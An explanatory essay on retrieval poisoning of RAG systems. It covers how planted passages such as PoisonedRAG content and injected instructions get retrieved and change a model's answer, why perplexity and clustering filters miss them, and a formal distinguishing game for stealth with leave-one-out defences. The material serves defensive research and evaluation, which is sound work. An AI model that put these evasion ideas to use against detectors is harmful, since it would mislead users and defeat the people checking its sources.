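# Stealth in retrieval poisoning attacks, defined and tested as a distinguishing game

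## Retrieval poisoning and the loose meanings of stealth

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), gives the usual reasons for its spread: a language model on its own lacks information about events after its training, and it tends to fill the gaps with plausible inventions.

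The answer now depends on documents that almost anybody may have written, so someone who plants a few misleading passages where the system will find them can change what its users read. This is called retrieval poisoning, and work on it makes up 28.4% of the RAG security literature in the survey's count, more than any other topic. Many of the papers that propose such attacks describe them as stealthy, and some call them "indistinguishable" from ordinary text. How meaningful those descriptions are depends on who was looking for the poison and what tools they used.

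### How a RAG system answers a question

Before it receives any queries, the system cuts its documents into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system then handles each query in two steps.

In the retrieval step, the system also turns the query into a vector, scores every passage in the database by how close its vector is to the query's, and keeps the k best. These k passages, often five or ten, are the retrieved set. In the generation step, the system joins a standing instruction, the retrieved set and the query into one long text, and the language model writes its answer from that text. The database may hold millions of passages, but the model receives only these k. In the notation of *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), the retriever R maps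 a query q and a database D to a retrieved set D_q, and the generator G maps q and D_q to an answer y.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both steps go wrong. The query, from a collection of questions about current news called RealtimeQA, is how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona are now complete. The dataset's correct answer is 5, which was the count when the question was written and may have changed since. Without the attack, the retrieved set contains news reports about the building, including one on its expected completion date. The attacker wants the system to answer 3, the target answer, and plants a passage that praises the architecture and says twice that three central towers are finished. The retriever returns it with the benign passages (those the attacker did not plant), and Llama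 2, an open model from Meta, answers 3.

### What a poisoned passage has to achieve

The planted passage got into the retrieved set and then changed the answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) named these two separate steps the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Roughly, the chance that an attack works is the chance that the retriever selects the poison multiplied by the chance that the model then gives the target answer, so the attack fails if either is close to zero.

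Zou and colleagues' comparison of attacks supports this. They used questions from Natural Questions, a standard set with a database drawn from Wikipedia, and measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked queries for which the system gives the target answer. An older attack plants strings of meaningless characters that match queries well in vector form. Those strings filled 99% of the places in the retrieved set but produced the target answer for only 1% of queries. Fluent false text with nothing added to help retrieval filled 48% of the places and succeeded on 69% of queries. Their own passages, built to meet both conditions, filled 96% of the places and succeeded on 97% of queries.

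Poisoned passages also differ in how they influence the model. The Sagrada Familia passage contains a false statement, which the model treats as evidence. Choudhary and colleagues call this content-poisoning. In instruction-poisoning, also called prompt injection, the passage instead tells the model how to answer a certain question. An ordinary newspaper article could give the wrong number of towers, but an order to a model would look out of place in one. Zou and colleagues accordingly rate injected instructions as less stealthy, and point out that earlier detectors catch them with few false alarms. Choudhary and colleagues grant that false content may look less suspicious to a human reader, but they found that both kinds leave comparable traces inside the model.

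### What the attacker may do

The threat model here is from Choudhary and colleagues. The attacker can add a few passages to the database but cannot edit or delete existing ones. The corruption fraction ε limits the attacker to at most εk of the k retrieved passages, rounded down. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means one passage. Since the retrieved set has a fixed size, a poisoned passage replaces the benign passage with the lowest score, and the other nine remain. The attack therefore has to succeed even though the retrieved set still contains correct evidence.

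This assumption is reasonable for a system that reads the open web. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) also makes it, comparing it to search engines' continual indexing of new pages. Zou and colleagues list the likely routes: fake news posts, malicious websites, an insider with access to a company's files, and edits to Wikipedia, where they cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of documents. A Wikipedia edit fits the threat model only if it adds a false sentence without removing the true figure. Removing the figure would make the attack much easier.

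Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. In Zou and colleagues' work, the attacker cannot read the database or query the language model, and may or may not know the retriever. In *MIRAGE*, by Chen, He and colleagues (2025), the attacker can plant only one document and doesn't know how users word their questions. Choudhary and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the system and its database. Their assumption is better for testing whether stealth is possible at all, because an attacker who is caught with full knowledge is unlikely to do better with less.

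### PoisonedRAG and the claim that a few passages suffice

The belief that poisoning takes very little effort comes largely from *PoisonedRAG*. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the target answer to 97% of the 100 questions they attacked. The rates were 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, two question sets with larger databases. Later papers often repeat the ratio of five texts to millions.

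It is also the wrong ratio for judging stealth. By default their system retrieved five passages, and the attacker had planted five. Since nearly all of the poison was retrieved, the model usually read a set in which almost every passage supported the falsehood. Such a set contains hardly any correct evidence for the poison to overcome, and hardly any benign text for it to differ from. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned passages among the five, for the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever. The attack success rates were:

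| Poisoned passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Poisoning one passage in five thus changed about half the answers, which is still a serious weakness, though well below 97%. Even when only about a tenth of the fifty passages retrieved were poisoned, the attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

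Choudhary and colleagues later tested retrieved sets with one poisoned passage in ten on five language models and three question sets, with no defence in place. PoisonedRAG-style passages succeeded on 5% to 30% of queries, even with the text of each passage doubled to strengthen it. Passages containing instructions succeeded on 3% to 88%, depending mostly on the model. A small minority of the retrieved passages can therefore control the answer often enough to be a concern, though far from always. A claim of stealth is meaningful only when the poisoned passages are a minority, because only then are they retrieved alongside benign ones.

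### What authors have meant by "stealthy"

Some authors use stealth to mean deceiving the reader. RAG systems often show users the passages behind an answer, so *The RAG Paradox* (2025) requires poisoned documents to look natural and credible to users. *MIRAGE*, by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model in place of the reader to rank documents by fluency and coherence, and concludes that its documents are indistinguishable from benign content to both human and algorithmic auditors. The ranking cannot support that conclusion because it includes no benign documents. It compares seven attacks, whose average ranks on each question set add up to 28, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 7. It shows only that some poisoned documents read better than others. On the biomedical questions with a single fact as the target, *MIRAGE*'s documents averaged 5.64, where higher is better, and PoisonedRAG's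 averaged 5.79.

A more common measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a text surprises a language model. The model reads the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. For a text x of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

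where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though it had been choosing blindly among twenty equally likely options at each step. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores very high. A perplexity filter discards whatever scores above some threshold.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that computes it, so the same passage can get a different score from each model; *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports two, one from GPT-2 and one from Llama 2. The formula has no term for the query, the answer or the truth, so a well-written false sentence scores like any other well-written sentence. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) aims to make poison difficult for the owners of a RAG system to detect, but the only stealth term in its training objective is perplexity.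 An attack can do well on that term without meeting that goal.

In the last and most concrete usage, an attack is stealthy if it gets past a particular defence. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports superior stealthiness against a set of existing RAG defences. *CamoDocs* (2026) tests its documents against TrustRAG, a defence that groups passages by their vectors and removes suspiciously tight clusters. Stealth in this test depended on the number of planted documents. With 25 per query instead of the usual ten, only 48% of the poison remained after TrustRAG's filtering, and the attack success rate fell to 19%. The paper attributes this to the denser and more distinct cluster that so many similar documents form.

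### One detector at a time

In each of these usages, "stealthy" means that a particular detector, whether a reader, a threshold or a clustering routine, failed to catch the attack, so a different detector could give a different verdict. *RefineRAG* (2026), for example, scores attacks by perplexity, grammatical errors and repetition. PoisonedRAG's fluent version does better on perplexity than RefineRAG's own passages, with a lower score of 55 against 118. The paper still counts PoisonedRAG as more exposed, because its passages copy the query and repeat themselves, which a duplicate filter could pick up. Zou and colleagues had run a duplicate filter and found that it made no difference to their attack, but it removed only texts that were identical character for character. A filter for near-copies could give a different result, so a claim that an attack passes deduplication needs to specify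 the filter.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, observed that perplexity filters easily detect older, garbled poisoned documents. Attackers can lower the perplexity, but language models still recognise the resulting text as unnatural. A later version of the paper, *Adversarial Decoding* (2024), used this observation to build a filter that asks GPT-4o whether a text is readable. The filter was effective against an earlier method's low-perplexity documents and wrongly flagged few legitimate ones, but it was not effective against documents produced by the paper's own method. Those documents are stealthier than earlier ones against the two filters tested, but the experiment does not show whether a different filter would detect them.

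The same detector can also give different results on the same attack. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applied one perplexity threshold to two sets of PoisonedRAG passages. The threshold missed all of the published passages, but only 6% of those regenerated from the attack's template for a medical database.

Evading a named filter shows that at least one detector fails, but an attack is undetectable only if every detector fails. No list of evaded filters can prove that, particularly when the filters are similar. The filters above examine the wording or vectors of passages, and none checks the system's answer, although the attack's purpose was to change it. Choudhary and colleagues wanted a definition that does not depend on the choice of filter, so they defined stealth as a game. A defender receives a clean and a poisoned retrieved set for the same query and must pick out the poisoned one.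 The attack is stealthy only to the extent that no defender with feasible computing time can do much better than random guessing.

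## Stating stealth as a game between attacker and defender

Choudhary and colleagues first posted their paper on the Stealth Attack Distinguishability Game in June 2025 and published it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. The players are an attacker, a defender, and an arbiter who runs the retriever and tosses a coin. Each game uses one RAG system, one database D and one corruption fraction ε.

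### The moves

1. The arbiter draws a query q at random, for instance the one about the towers of the Sagrada Familia.
2. The arbiter also draws the target answer s′, say "3". The attacker therefore can't choose a falsehood that happens to be easy to support.
3. The arbiter runs the retriever R on the untouched database and obtains the clean set, R(q, D).
4. The attacker, who is told the query and the target answer, writes a group P of at most εk passages. The arbiter adds these to the database and retrieves again, which gives the poisoned set, R(q, D ∪ P). The two sets differ in at most εk passages.
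5. The arbiter tosses a fair coin b and hands the defender the query and both sets. The poisoned set comes first if b = 0 and second if b = 1.
6. The defender names a position b′ and wins if b′ = b.

The coin makes guessing worth exactly one half. Without it, a defender could win every game by always pointing at the second set.

The defender may inspect the language model's internals while the model processes each set, and has a small sample of benign passages for comparison. The arbiter does not reveal the target answer. The defender must also have no copy of the original database, because anyone with a copy could check which set contains a passage that was never in the database.

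### From win rate to advantage

Write A for the attacker and B for the defender. The defender's advantage is the distance between the chance of winning and one half:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A,B) = \left|\Pr[b'=b]-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The probability covers every random choice in the game: the query, the target answer, the coin, and any randomness in the system or the defender. A win rate of 0.50 gives an advantage of 0, and a win rate of 1.00 gives the maximum advantage of 0.50. Choudhary and colleagues report an average win rate of 0.78 for their own defender, which gives an advantage of 0.28. Some cryptographers double the advantage so that it runs from 0 to 1, which turns 0.28 into 0.56, so readers need to know which scale a quoted advantage uses.

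An attack A is τ-stealthy if

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A,B)\le\tau\quad\text{for every efficient defender } B,$$

and perfectly stealthy if this holds with τ = 0. Since no advantage can exceed one half, every attack is 0.5-stealthy, however crude. The word therefore needs a number with it.

Stealth is hard to prove mostly because the definition must hold for every defender. A defender who wins 78% of games proves that the attack is not τ-stealthy for any τ below 0.28, but one who wins 50% doesn't prove that other defenders would do no better. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), a paper on tampering with training data, provides an example. It reports that no standard measure of stealth exists for poisoning attacks and grades them by the kind of statistic they disturb. The crudest attacks change the number of samples, and others change the distribution of one feature. The paper's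 own attack changes how two features vary together without changing the distribution of either. A detector that examines features one at a time has no advantage against this attack, but one that examines them in pairs may have a large advantage.

In the definition, the attack is also fixed before the defender is chosen, so the possible defenders include those designed with that attack in mind. If an attacker's passages all share an odd phrase, one of these defenders searches for that phrase, even if nobody running a real system would think to look for it.

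### What the game takes from cryptography

*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) used this form to study encryption meant to leak not even a single fact about a message. One application was card games over the telephone, where revealing even the colour of a hidden card would give away too much. The paper considers any yes-or-no fact about the message that is true with some probability p of at least one half. Anyone can be right with probability p by always answering yes, so the paper measures an eavesdropper's advantage by how far the chance of a right answer rises above p. For example, p is one half for the colour of a card and three quarters for the statement that a card is not a heart, so an eavesdropper who is right about the latter 75% of the time has no advantage.

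Modern definitions usually turn this into a game. In the version in Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004), the adversary chooses two messages, a challenger tosses a coin b to decide which one to encrypt, and the adversary makes a guess b̂ about which one was encrypted. The adversary's advantage is |Pr[b̂ = b] − 1/2|, as in the RAG game.

Behind the formula is a more general idea, computational indistinguishability. Two probability distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm behaves noticeably differently on samples from one than on samples from the other. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, state it this way for distributions P and Q and an algorithm B that answers 0 or 1:

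$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[B(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[B(Z)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The right-hand side stands for a quantity that shrinks very fast as λ grows. In the RAG game, a sample Z is the query with an ordered pair of sets. One distribution puts the clean set first and the other puts the poisoned set first. Because the coin is fair,

$$\Pr[b'=b]-\tfrac12=\tfrac12\Big(\Pr[b'=1\mid b=1]-\Pr[b'=1\mid b=0]\Big),$$

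so the advantage in the game is half of the difference in the general definition. A defender with a win rate of 0.78 might, for example, answer "second" in 78% of the games where the poison is second and in 22% of those where it is first. The difference is 0.56 and the advantage 0.28.

In their RAG game, Choudhary and colleagues made the defender the guesser, a role the attacker plays in the encryption game. A small advantage therefore means that the poison is well hidden, whereas in encryption it favors the honest side.

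Choudhary and colleagues also omit the security parameter, the λ in the general definition. This is a number, such as the length of a key, that the designer of a cipher can increase at will. As Shoup explains, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in this number, and the advantage must eventually fall below the inverse of every polynomial. Kalavasis and colleagues give 1/2ⁿ as a quantity that qualifies and 1/n¹⁰ as one that does not. Choudhary and colleagues require the defender to run in polynomial time, but don't say what quantity the time is polynomial in. The model's context window caps the length of the input, which would be the natural choice, and the database, the model and k are all fixed. Read strictly, the requirement therefore seems to exclude no defender, however slow. This is an inference from the definition, and Choudhary and colleagues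 plainly intended a real limit. A claim about an actual system can include an explicit time limit, for example that no defender who uses less than a minute on one graphics processor per query has an advantage above 0.05.

### Credit for being reliably wrong

Because of the absolute value, a defender who wins 10% of games has an advantage of 0.40, the same as one who wins 90%. This is harmless in the definition because the first defender could win 90% of games by reversing every answer. The reversed defender is just as efficient, so the definition already covers it.

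Taking the absolute value can mislead when the formula is applied to a single defender's measured score. A defender has to decide before an attack whether high or low scores indicate poison. If high scores indicate poison in one attack and low scores in another, reversing the answers fixes the second case but ruins the first, and a defender who does not know which attack is under way cannot choose correctly between them. In one setting that Choudhary and colleagues tested, a version of their defender won only 41% of games. The formula turns that into an advantage of 0.09, although the defender did worse than random guessing.

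Chance can also produce a positive advantage. Someone who guesses at random in 100 games will seldom win exactly 50, and the absolute value counts a deviation in either direction as skill. On average, such a guesser would show an advantage of about 0.04. The win rate and the number of games are therefore more informative than the advantage.

### A choice between two sets, and a verdict on one

In Shoup's game the adversary receives one encrypted text, while the defender in the RAG game receives both the clean and the poisoned set for the same query. No deployed defender has a clean set to compare against. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* describes these defenders as filters that score each retrieved document and pass or block it before the language model reads it.

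Having the twin set makes the defender's task much easier. When one passage in ten is poisoned, the defender can discard the nine passages that the two sets share, leaving one from each set, one of which is the poison. The defender then has to choose between two passages instead of searching ten for a planted passage that may not be there.

The game has a worse problem, which Choudhary and colleagues do not mention when they define it. Because a standard retriever scores every passage independently, adding passages to a database can never lower the k best scores, and a new passage enters the top k only by outscoring the one it replaces. The poisoned set therefore has the higher total retrieval score whenever it contains any poison, ties aside. A defender able to run the retriever's scoring function could win every such game without reading the passages, by adding up each set's scores and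 picking the larger total.

The same defender would also flag an honest news article published yesterday. An advantage of 0.50 therefore shows only that one set contains a newer passage, not that the passage is poisoned. The rules don't specify whether the defender may run the retriever, but a definition that covers every efficient defender presumably covers this one. The flaw does not explain the measured 0.78, because Choudhary and colleagues' defender ignores retrieval scores, and their experiments inserted the poison directly into clean sets. But the definition has to be fixed before anyone can apply it literally. The arbiter could add an honest new passage to the database on the clean side, good enough to be retrieved, so that both sets contain a new passage and the defender has to tell which one is false.

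All this help for the defender makes a low advantage more impressive. A short calculation, again not in the paper, gives the size of the effect. Take any detector that examines one set at a time. Let t be its detection rate, the share of poisoned sets that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of clean sets that it flags. It can play the game as follows: examine both sets, choose the flagged one if it flagged exactly one, and otherwise toss a coin. Let u be the probability that it flags only the poisoned set and v the probability that it flags only the clean one. Then

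$$\Pr[\text{win}]=u+\tfrac12(1-u-v)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(u-v)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(t-f).$$

The last step holds because the cases in which the detector flags both sets add equally to t and f. So if no efficient defender has an advantage above τ, no efficient single-set detector can have a detection rate more than 2τ above its false-positive rate. Against a 0.01-stealthy attack, an efficient detector that flags 5% of clean sets would catch at most 7% of poisoned ones. That would be a strong result for the attacker, and it would also apply to efficient detectors that have not been built yet.

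However, it would hold only for detectors that work from the same material. The operator of a real system may also know who posted a document, when it arrived, and which other queries have retrieved it, so an attack that is perfectly stealthy in the game could still be easy to find in the logs. For example, Arzanipour and colleagues describe a filter that suppresses documents retrieved almost exclusively for a narrow group of queries. A defender needs results from many queries to use this filter, but the game provides results from only one.

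A defender with a high advantage when comparing two sets may still do poorly when given only one. Suppose the defender computes one suspicion score for each set. Scores for clean sets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, depending on the query, and poison always adds exactly 1. A defender who sees both sets can pick the one with the higher score and win every time. But a defender who sees only one set can barely tell whether it is poisoned, because a score of 60 could come from a clean set for one query or a poisoned set for another. Flagging every score above 95 would catch 6% of poisoned sets and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones.

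### Win rate, AUROC and the threshold

Choudhary and colleagues' defender is of this one-score type. It computes a number for each set from how unevenly the model spreads its attention over the passages, and names the set with the higher number. For any such defender with score s, leaving ties aside, the win rate is

$$\Pr\big[s(\text{poisoned set for } q) > s(\text{clean set for } q)\big].$$

This closely resembles a standard summary of detector quality, the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one:

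$$\Pr\big[s(\text{poisoned set for } q) > s(\text{clean set for } r)\big],$$

where r is a second query, drawn independently of q. The win rate is thus the paired counterpart of the AUROC. It removes all the variation between queries, as a medical trial does when it compares each patient before and after treatment. In the invented example the win rate is 1.00 and the AUROC is 0.51. Pairing usually helps when scores vary widely from query to query, although one can construct scores for which it hurts. Either way, nobody should read a win rate of 0.78 as an AUROC of 0.78. It would be useful to have both from the same experiment, since the gap between them shows how much the defender owes to the clean twin.

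Even the AUROC overstates how well a deployed filter works, because it measures only how well the scores rank items, and the filter also needs a threshold chosen in advance. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* padded poisoned medical documents to the length of clean ones with shuffled filler words, then ran its own trained detector on them. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the poison at the threshold it actually used. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1%. Most of the misses therefore came from a threshold that suited other documents but not these. The experiment scored single documents rather than whole retrieved sets, but a filter for sets would also need a threshold. The paper also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, 12 of which gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use.

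The game also doesn't reflect how common poisoning is in practice, because the defender knows that exactly one of the two sets is poisoned. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the results of one query in a thousand, and a filter flags 80% of poisoned sets and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 queries, the filter will raise 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. That is about 62 false alarms for every correct one, and the operator may well switch the filter off as a result.

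Some definitions in other fields are based on alarms. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026), which studies a dishonest member of a team of robots, calls an attack stealthy if each of two specified detectors raises, on average, at most a small number of extra alarms compared with honest behaviour. This fits the operator's situation better because the comparison is with the ordinary rate of false alarms, which doesn't require an honest version of the same episode. The drawback is that stealth again depends on a short list of detectors, and the paper notes that its model does not cover a further kind of check.

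### Why stealth needs a success rate beside it

The formula for advantage does not depend on whether the attack worked. Choudhary and colleagues define success separately, as the system giving the target answer, so an attacker who never succeeds can still do well in the game.

An attacker could plant an exact copy of the tenth-ranked passage, which would tie with the original for the last place in the retrieved set. Whichever of the two the retriever keeps, the poisoned set and the clean set contain the same ten texts in the same order, so no defender, with any amount of computing time, can tell them apart better than by guessing at random. The attack is perfectly stealthy, but it changes nothing, because the model receives the same text it would have received anyway. This example is not from the paper, though it uses only the paper's rules. It shows that stealth is easy to achieve on its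 own. So is success, since an attacker who doesn't mind being caught can be as blatant as necessary.

One might hope to take the missing half from another formal treatment. Arzanipour and colleagues, writing in September 2025, offered what they believed to be the first formal threat model for RAG systems. In their definition, an attacker adds a group of documents P to the database D, and the attack on a trigger query q* succeeds if

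$$R(q^*, D\cup P)\cap P\neq\varnothing,$$

that is, if the retriever returns at least one planted document. The definition has no stealth condition. Nor does it require any change in the answer: harmful or misleading output appears in the surrounding text as the attacker's goal, but the formula stops at retrieval. If the retriever happens to keep the planted copy of the tenth passage, the attack meets this definition of success and is perfectly stealthy in the game, and the user still gets the correct answer. Joining these two definitions would therefore not be enough. The success condition has to concern the answer.

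The omission is a little surprising, because the same paper defines a guessing game for another threat. A challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to include a certain document in the database. An attacker sees the document, a query and the system's answer, then guesses whether the document was included. The system protects privacy if the attacker's chance of being right differs only negligibly from one half. Arzanipour and colleagues use this game for document secrecy and define nothing similar for poisoning.

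Kalavasis and colleagues handle this more carefully in their work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers in a trained model. One of their definitions requires that activating the backdoor change the model's output, and a second requires that the same backdoor be undetectable. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* likewise counts an altered document as a successful attack only if the retriever still returns it, its false content is intact and it passes the filter. Applying these conditions together to each document is stricter than reporting two separate averages. The conditions cover only delivery to the model, though, so a claim about controlling answers would need one more.

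Averaging attack success and defender advantage separately can be very misleading. Suppose an attacker uses blatant poison on 10% of queries, where it always produces the target answer and a defender always spots it, and plants harmless copies on the other 90%. The attack success rate is 10%. The best defender wins on all of the first group and half of the second, for a win rate of 0.55 and an advantage of 0.05. The attack looks modestly successful and very hard to detect, even though the defender identifies the poisoned set every time the attack succeeds.

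The remedy is to compute the win rate only over queries for which the attack succeeded, and to report the success rate next to it. Choudhary and colleagues did the first part in their experiments, counting only attacks that had produced the target answer in an undefended system, but their formal definition does not include this restriction. Their average of 0.78 is therefore a better measure of hidden control than their definition requires, and it is not directly comparable with a win rate calculated over all queries, including those where the attack failed.

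## Why a few passages that control the answer should stand out

Choudhary and colleagues give a general reason to expect that some efficient defender will succeed whenever a few passages control the answer. For the question about the towers of the Sagrada Familia, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the retrieved passages that address the question support the correct answer, 5.
2. The system answers 3, which only the planted passage supports.
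3. The planted passage therefore outweighed the majority.
4. In clean sets, a minority of passages seldom outweighs the majority.
5. The poisoned set therefore differs from the clean one in a way that a defender can look for.

An attacker who learns of a perplexity filter can rewrite the planted passage until it reads well. The passage's greater influence on the answer is harder to remove because the attack depends on it. If the passage stops outweighing the others, the system goes back to its original answer, 5.

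The argument can still fail in two ways. The model may have learned the figure 3 in training, in which case no passage outweighed any other. A minority of passages may also prevail often in clean sets, and how often this happens has to be measured. Choudhary and colleagues observe that influence in benign sets tends to spread broadly over the passages, but that depends on the questions and the sources.

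### The four assumptions

Choudhary and colleagues limit their claim with four assumptions, including that the attacker controls less than half of the retrieved set (ε < 0.5). When most of the set is poisoned, the passages alone don't show which side is false, so no defence can guarantee a correct answer without outside information. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) set a stricter limit in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The benign passages with useful information must outnumber the malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not answer accurately from the passages. For example, if the question is how many towers the basilica has, nine benign articles on its stonework don't help counter one malicious article that gives a number.

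The benign passages must also agree on the correct answer, and at least two must support it, a condition called benign-majority consensus with redundancy. Two supporters outnumber a single poisoned passage, but an attacker with k = 10 and ε = 0.4 can plant four, and outnumbering those takes five supporters.

Two assumptions remain. The first is that the defender can read the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the input, or those of an open substitute model. Only Choudhary and colleagues' way of measuring influence needs this access, and the general argument works with any other measure. The second is that the attack targets the content of the answer, using passages that state or strongly imply a particular wrong answer. This excludes attacks meant to change the tone of a reply or to extract private data.

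### Leave-one-out influence

The most direct way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it and run the system again. If the answer changes, it depended on that passage. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define a graded version of this leave-one-out test. For a retrieved set S, a query q and the answer y that the system gave, the influence of passage z_i is

$$I_i=\log p(y\mid q,S)-\log p(y\mid q,S\setminus\{z_i\}),$$

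where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.60 with the planted passage in the set and 0.03 without it. The influence is then log 20, or about 3.0. Scoring every passage takes k + 1 runs of the model, one with the full set and one for each removal.

If the four assumptions hold and only one passage is poisoned, the simple yes-or-no version should separate the two sets perfectly. In the poisoned set, removing the planted passage changes the answer back to 5. In the clean set, removing any one passage leaves at least one other that supports 5 and none that opposes it, so the answer stays the same. The redundancy assumption matters because if a clean set had only one passage supporting 5, removing it would also change the answer.

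The leave-one-out test can miss every poisoned passage when there are several. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) build a filter on leave-one-out runs and name this as its central weakness. If two planted passages state the same falsehood, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to matter. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing one agent has no effect if an identical copy can do its work. A defender can remove groups of passages instead. With ten passages, testing every group of up to two takes 55 removals and testing every group of up to four takes 385, which is slow but feasible.

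Benign passages can also dominate an answer, which is a more serious difficulty for the argument. Liu and colleagues note that in question answering and summarisation, only a few sources in a context usually have much effect on the response. *ConSens* (2025) tested this with sets of three documents and no attack, removing each document in turn and scoring how far the answer still relied on the supplied text. Removing the correct document lowered the score most in 89% of cases. The question had been written from that document, an abstract, so the other two probably didn't repeat its information. When Kumar and colleagues' filter removes a benign passage by mistake, it also tends to be one with a unique fact.

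The poisoned passage also doesn't always have the most influence on the answer. In *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026) replaced one of five documents with a poisoned one and collected cases in which the system then answered wrongly. Their influence score compares how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it reads one document alone and when it reads all five. The poisoned document had the highest score in 86% of the wrong answers and was always among the top three. The poison may not have caused some of the other 14%, since the experiment counted any wrong answer and not only the attacker's target. The results also contain an error, because the poison cannot rank in the top two less often than it ranks first, as reported for GPT-4 on Natural Questions.

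Low influence is ambiguous as well. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) treats a small effect from removing a passage as a sign that the model could already produce the answer from its training. By this measure, a planted passage would have little influence if it repeated a mistake the model would have made anyway, although the user would still get the target answer.

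High influence alone therefore does not identify an attack. The planted passage about the towers is unusual because it determined the answer even though other passages supported a different one, whereas the correct document in *ConSens* may not have been contradicted by any other passage. A defender can check for such disagreement directly, without measuring influence.

### A bound on success and stealth

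The following derivation is not in Choudhary and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their game. For each retrieved set, the defender runs the system on the whole set and records its answer. The defender then has the model answer the query from each passage alone, ignores any "I don't know" replies, and finds the most common answer. If the system's answer differs from the most common one, the defender flags the set. If two or more answers tie for most common, the defender does not flag it.

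As before, if exactly one set is flagged, the defender names it, and otherwise tosses a coin. With one poisoned passage in ten, the two sets share nine passages, so this takes only thirteen runs of the model, two on full sets and eleven on single passages.

Let p be the probability that the defender flags a poisoned set, and β the probability that the defender flags a clean one. As for any detector that examines one set at a time, the advantage is half the difference between these rates:

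$$\mathrm{Adv}=\tfrac12(p-\beta).$$

Next, p has to be related to the attack success rate, a. Let γ be the probability that the single-passage answers from a poisoned set yield no majority against the target answer, either because no answer leads or because the target itself does. Whenever the attack succeeds and there is a majority against the target, the system gives the target answer, the majority answer is something else, and the defender flags the set. At worst, every case without such a majority falls on a query where the attack succeeded. Even then,

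$$p\ge a-\gamma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Adv}\ge\tfrac12(a-\beta-\gamma).$$

This defender is efficient, so if the attack is τ-stealthy,

$$a\le 2\tau+\beta+\gamma.$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of queries and β and γ are both 0.1. The defender flags 10% of clean sets and at least 70% of poisoned ones, which gives an advantage of at least 0.3 and a win rate of at least 0.80. If no defender can get an advantage above 0.05 against another attack, with the same β and γ, that attack can succeed on at most 30% of queries.

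Knowing about the test helps the attacker very little, because the attacker can write anything in the planted passages but cannot change what the model answers from the benign ones. An attacker who plants one passage controls one of the answers counted.

The bound is trivial under Choudhary and colleagues' original rules, because a defender can win by adding up retrieval scores. It becomes informative once the arbiter adds a new, benign passage to the clean side. The derivation is the same, except that β is measured on clean sets that include this passage.

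### The bound with measured rates

An attack success rate of 0.8 is high. When Choudhary and colleagues poisoned one passage in ten, with web search as the source, only injected instructions reached that rate, and only against Llama 2 on one of the three question sets. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They edited one statement in the evidence to support a chosen wrong answer, then counted how often a model switched to that answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents. On trivia questions, seven commercial models switched 20% to 25% of the time on average when told to trust the documents, and 8% to 13% when allowed to rely on their own knowledge. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters switched 34% to 43% of the time when told to trust the documents.

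Zhou and colleagues did not test a planted minority against an honest majority, so these figures are only a rough guide to a. They still indicate where the bound stops being useful. At a = 0.2, with β and γ both at 0.1, it guarantees only an advantage of 0.

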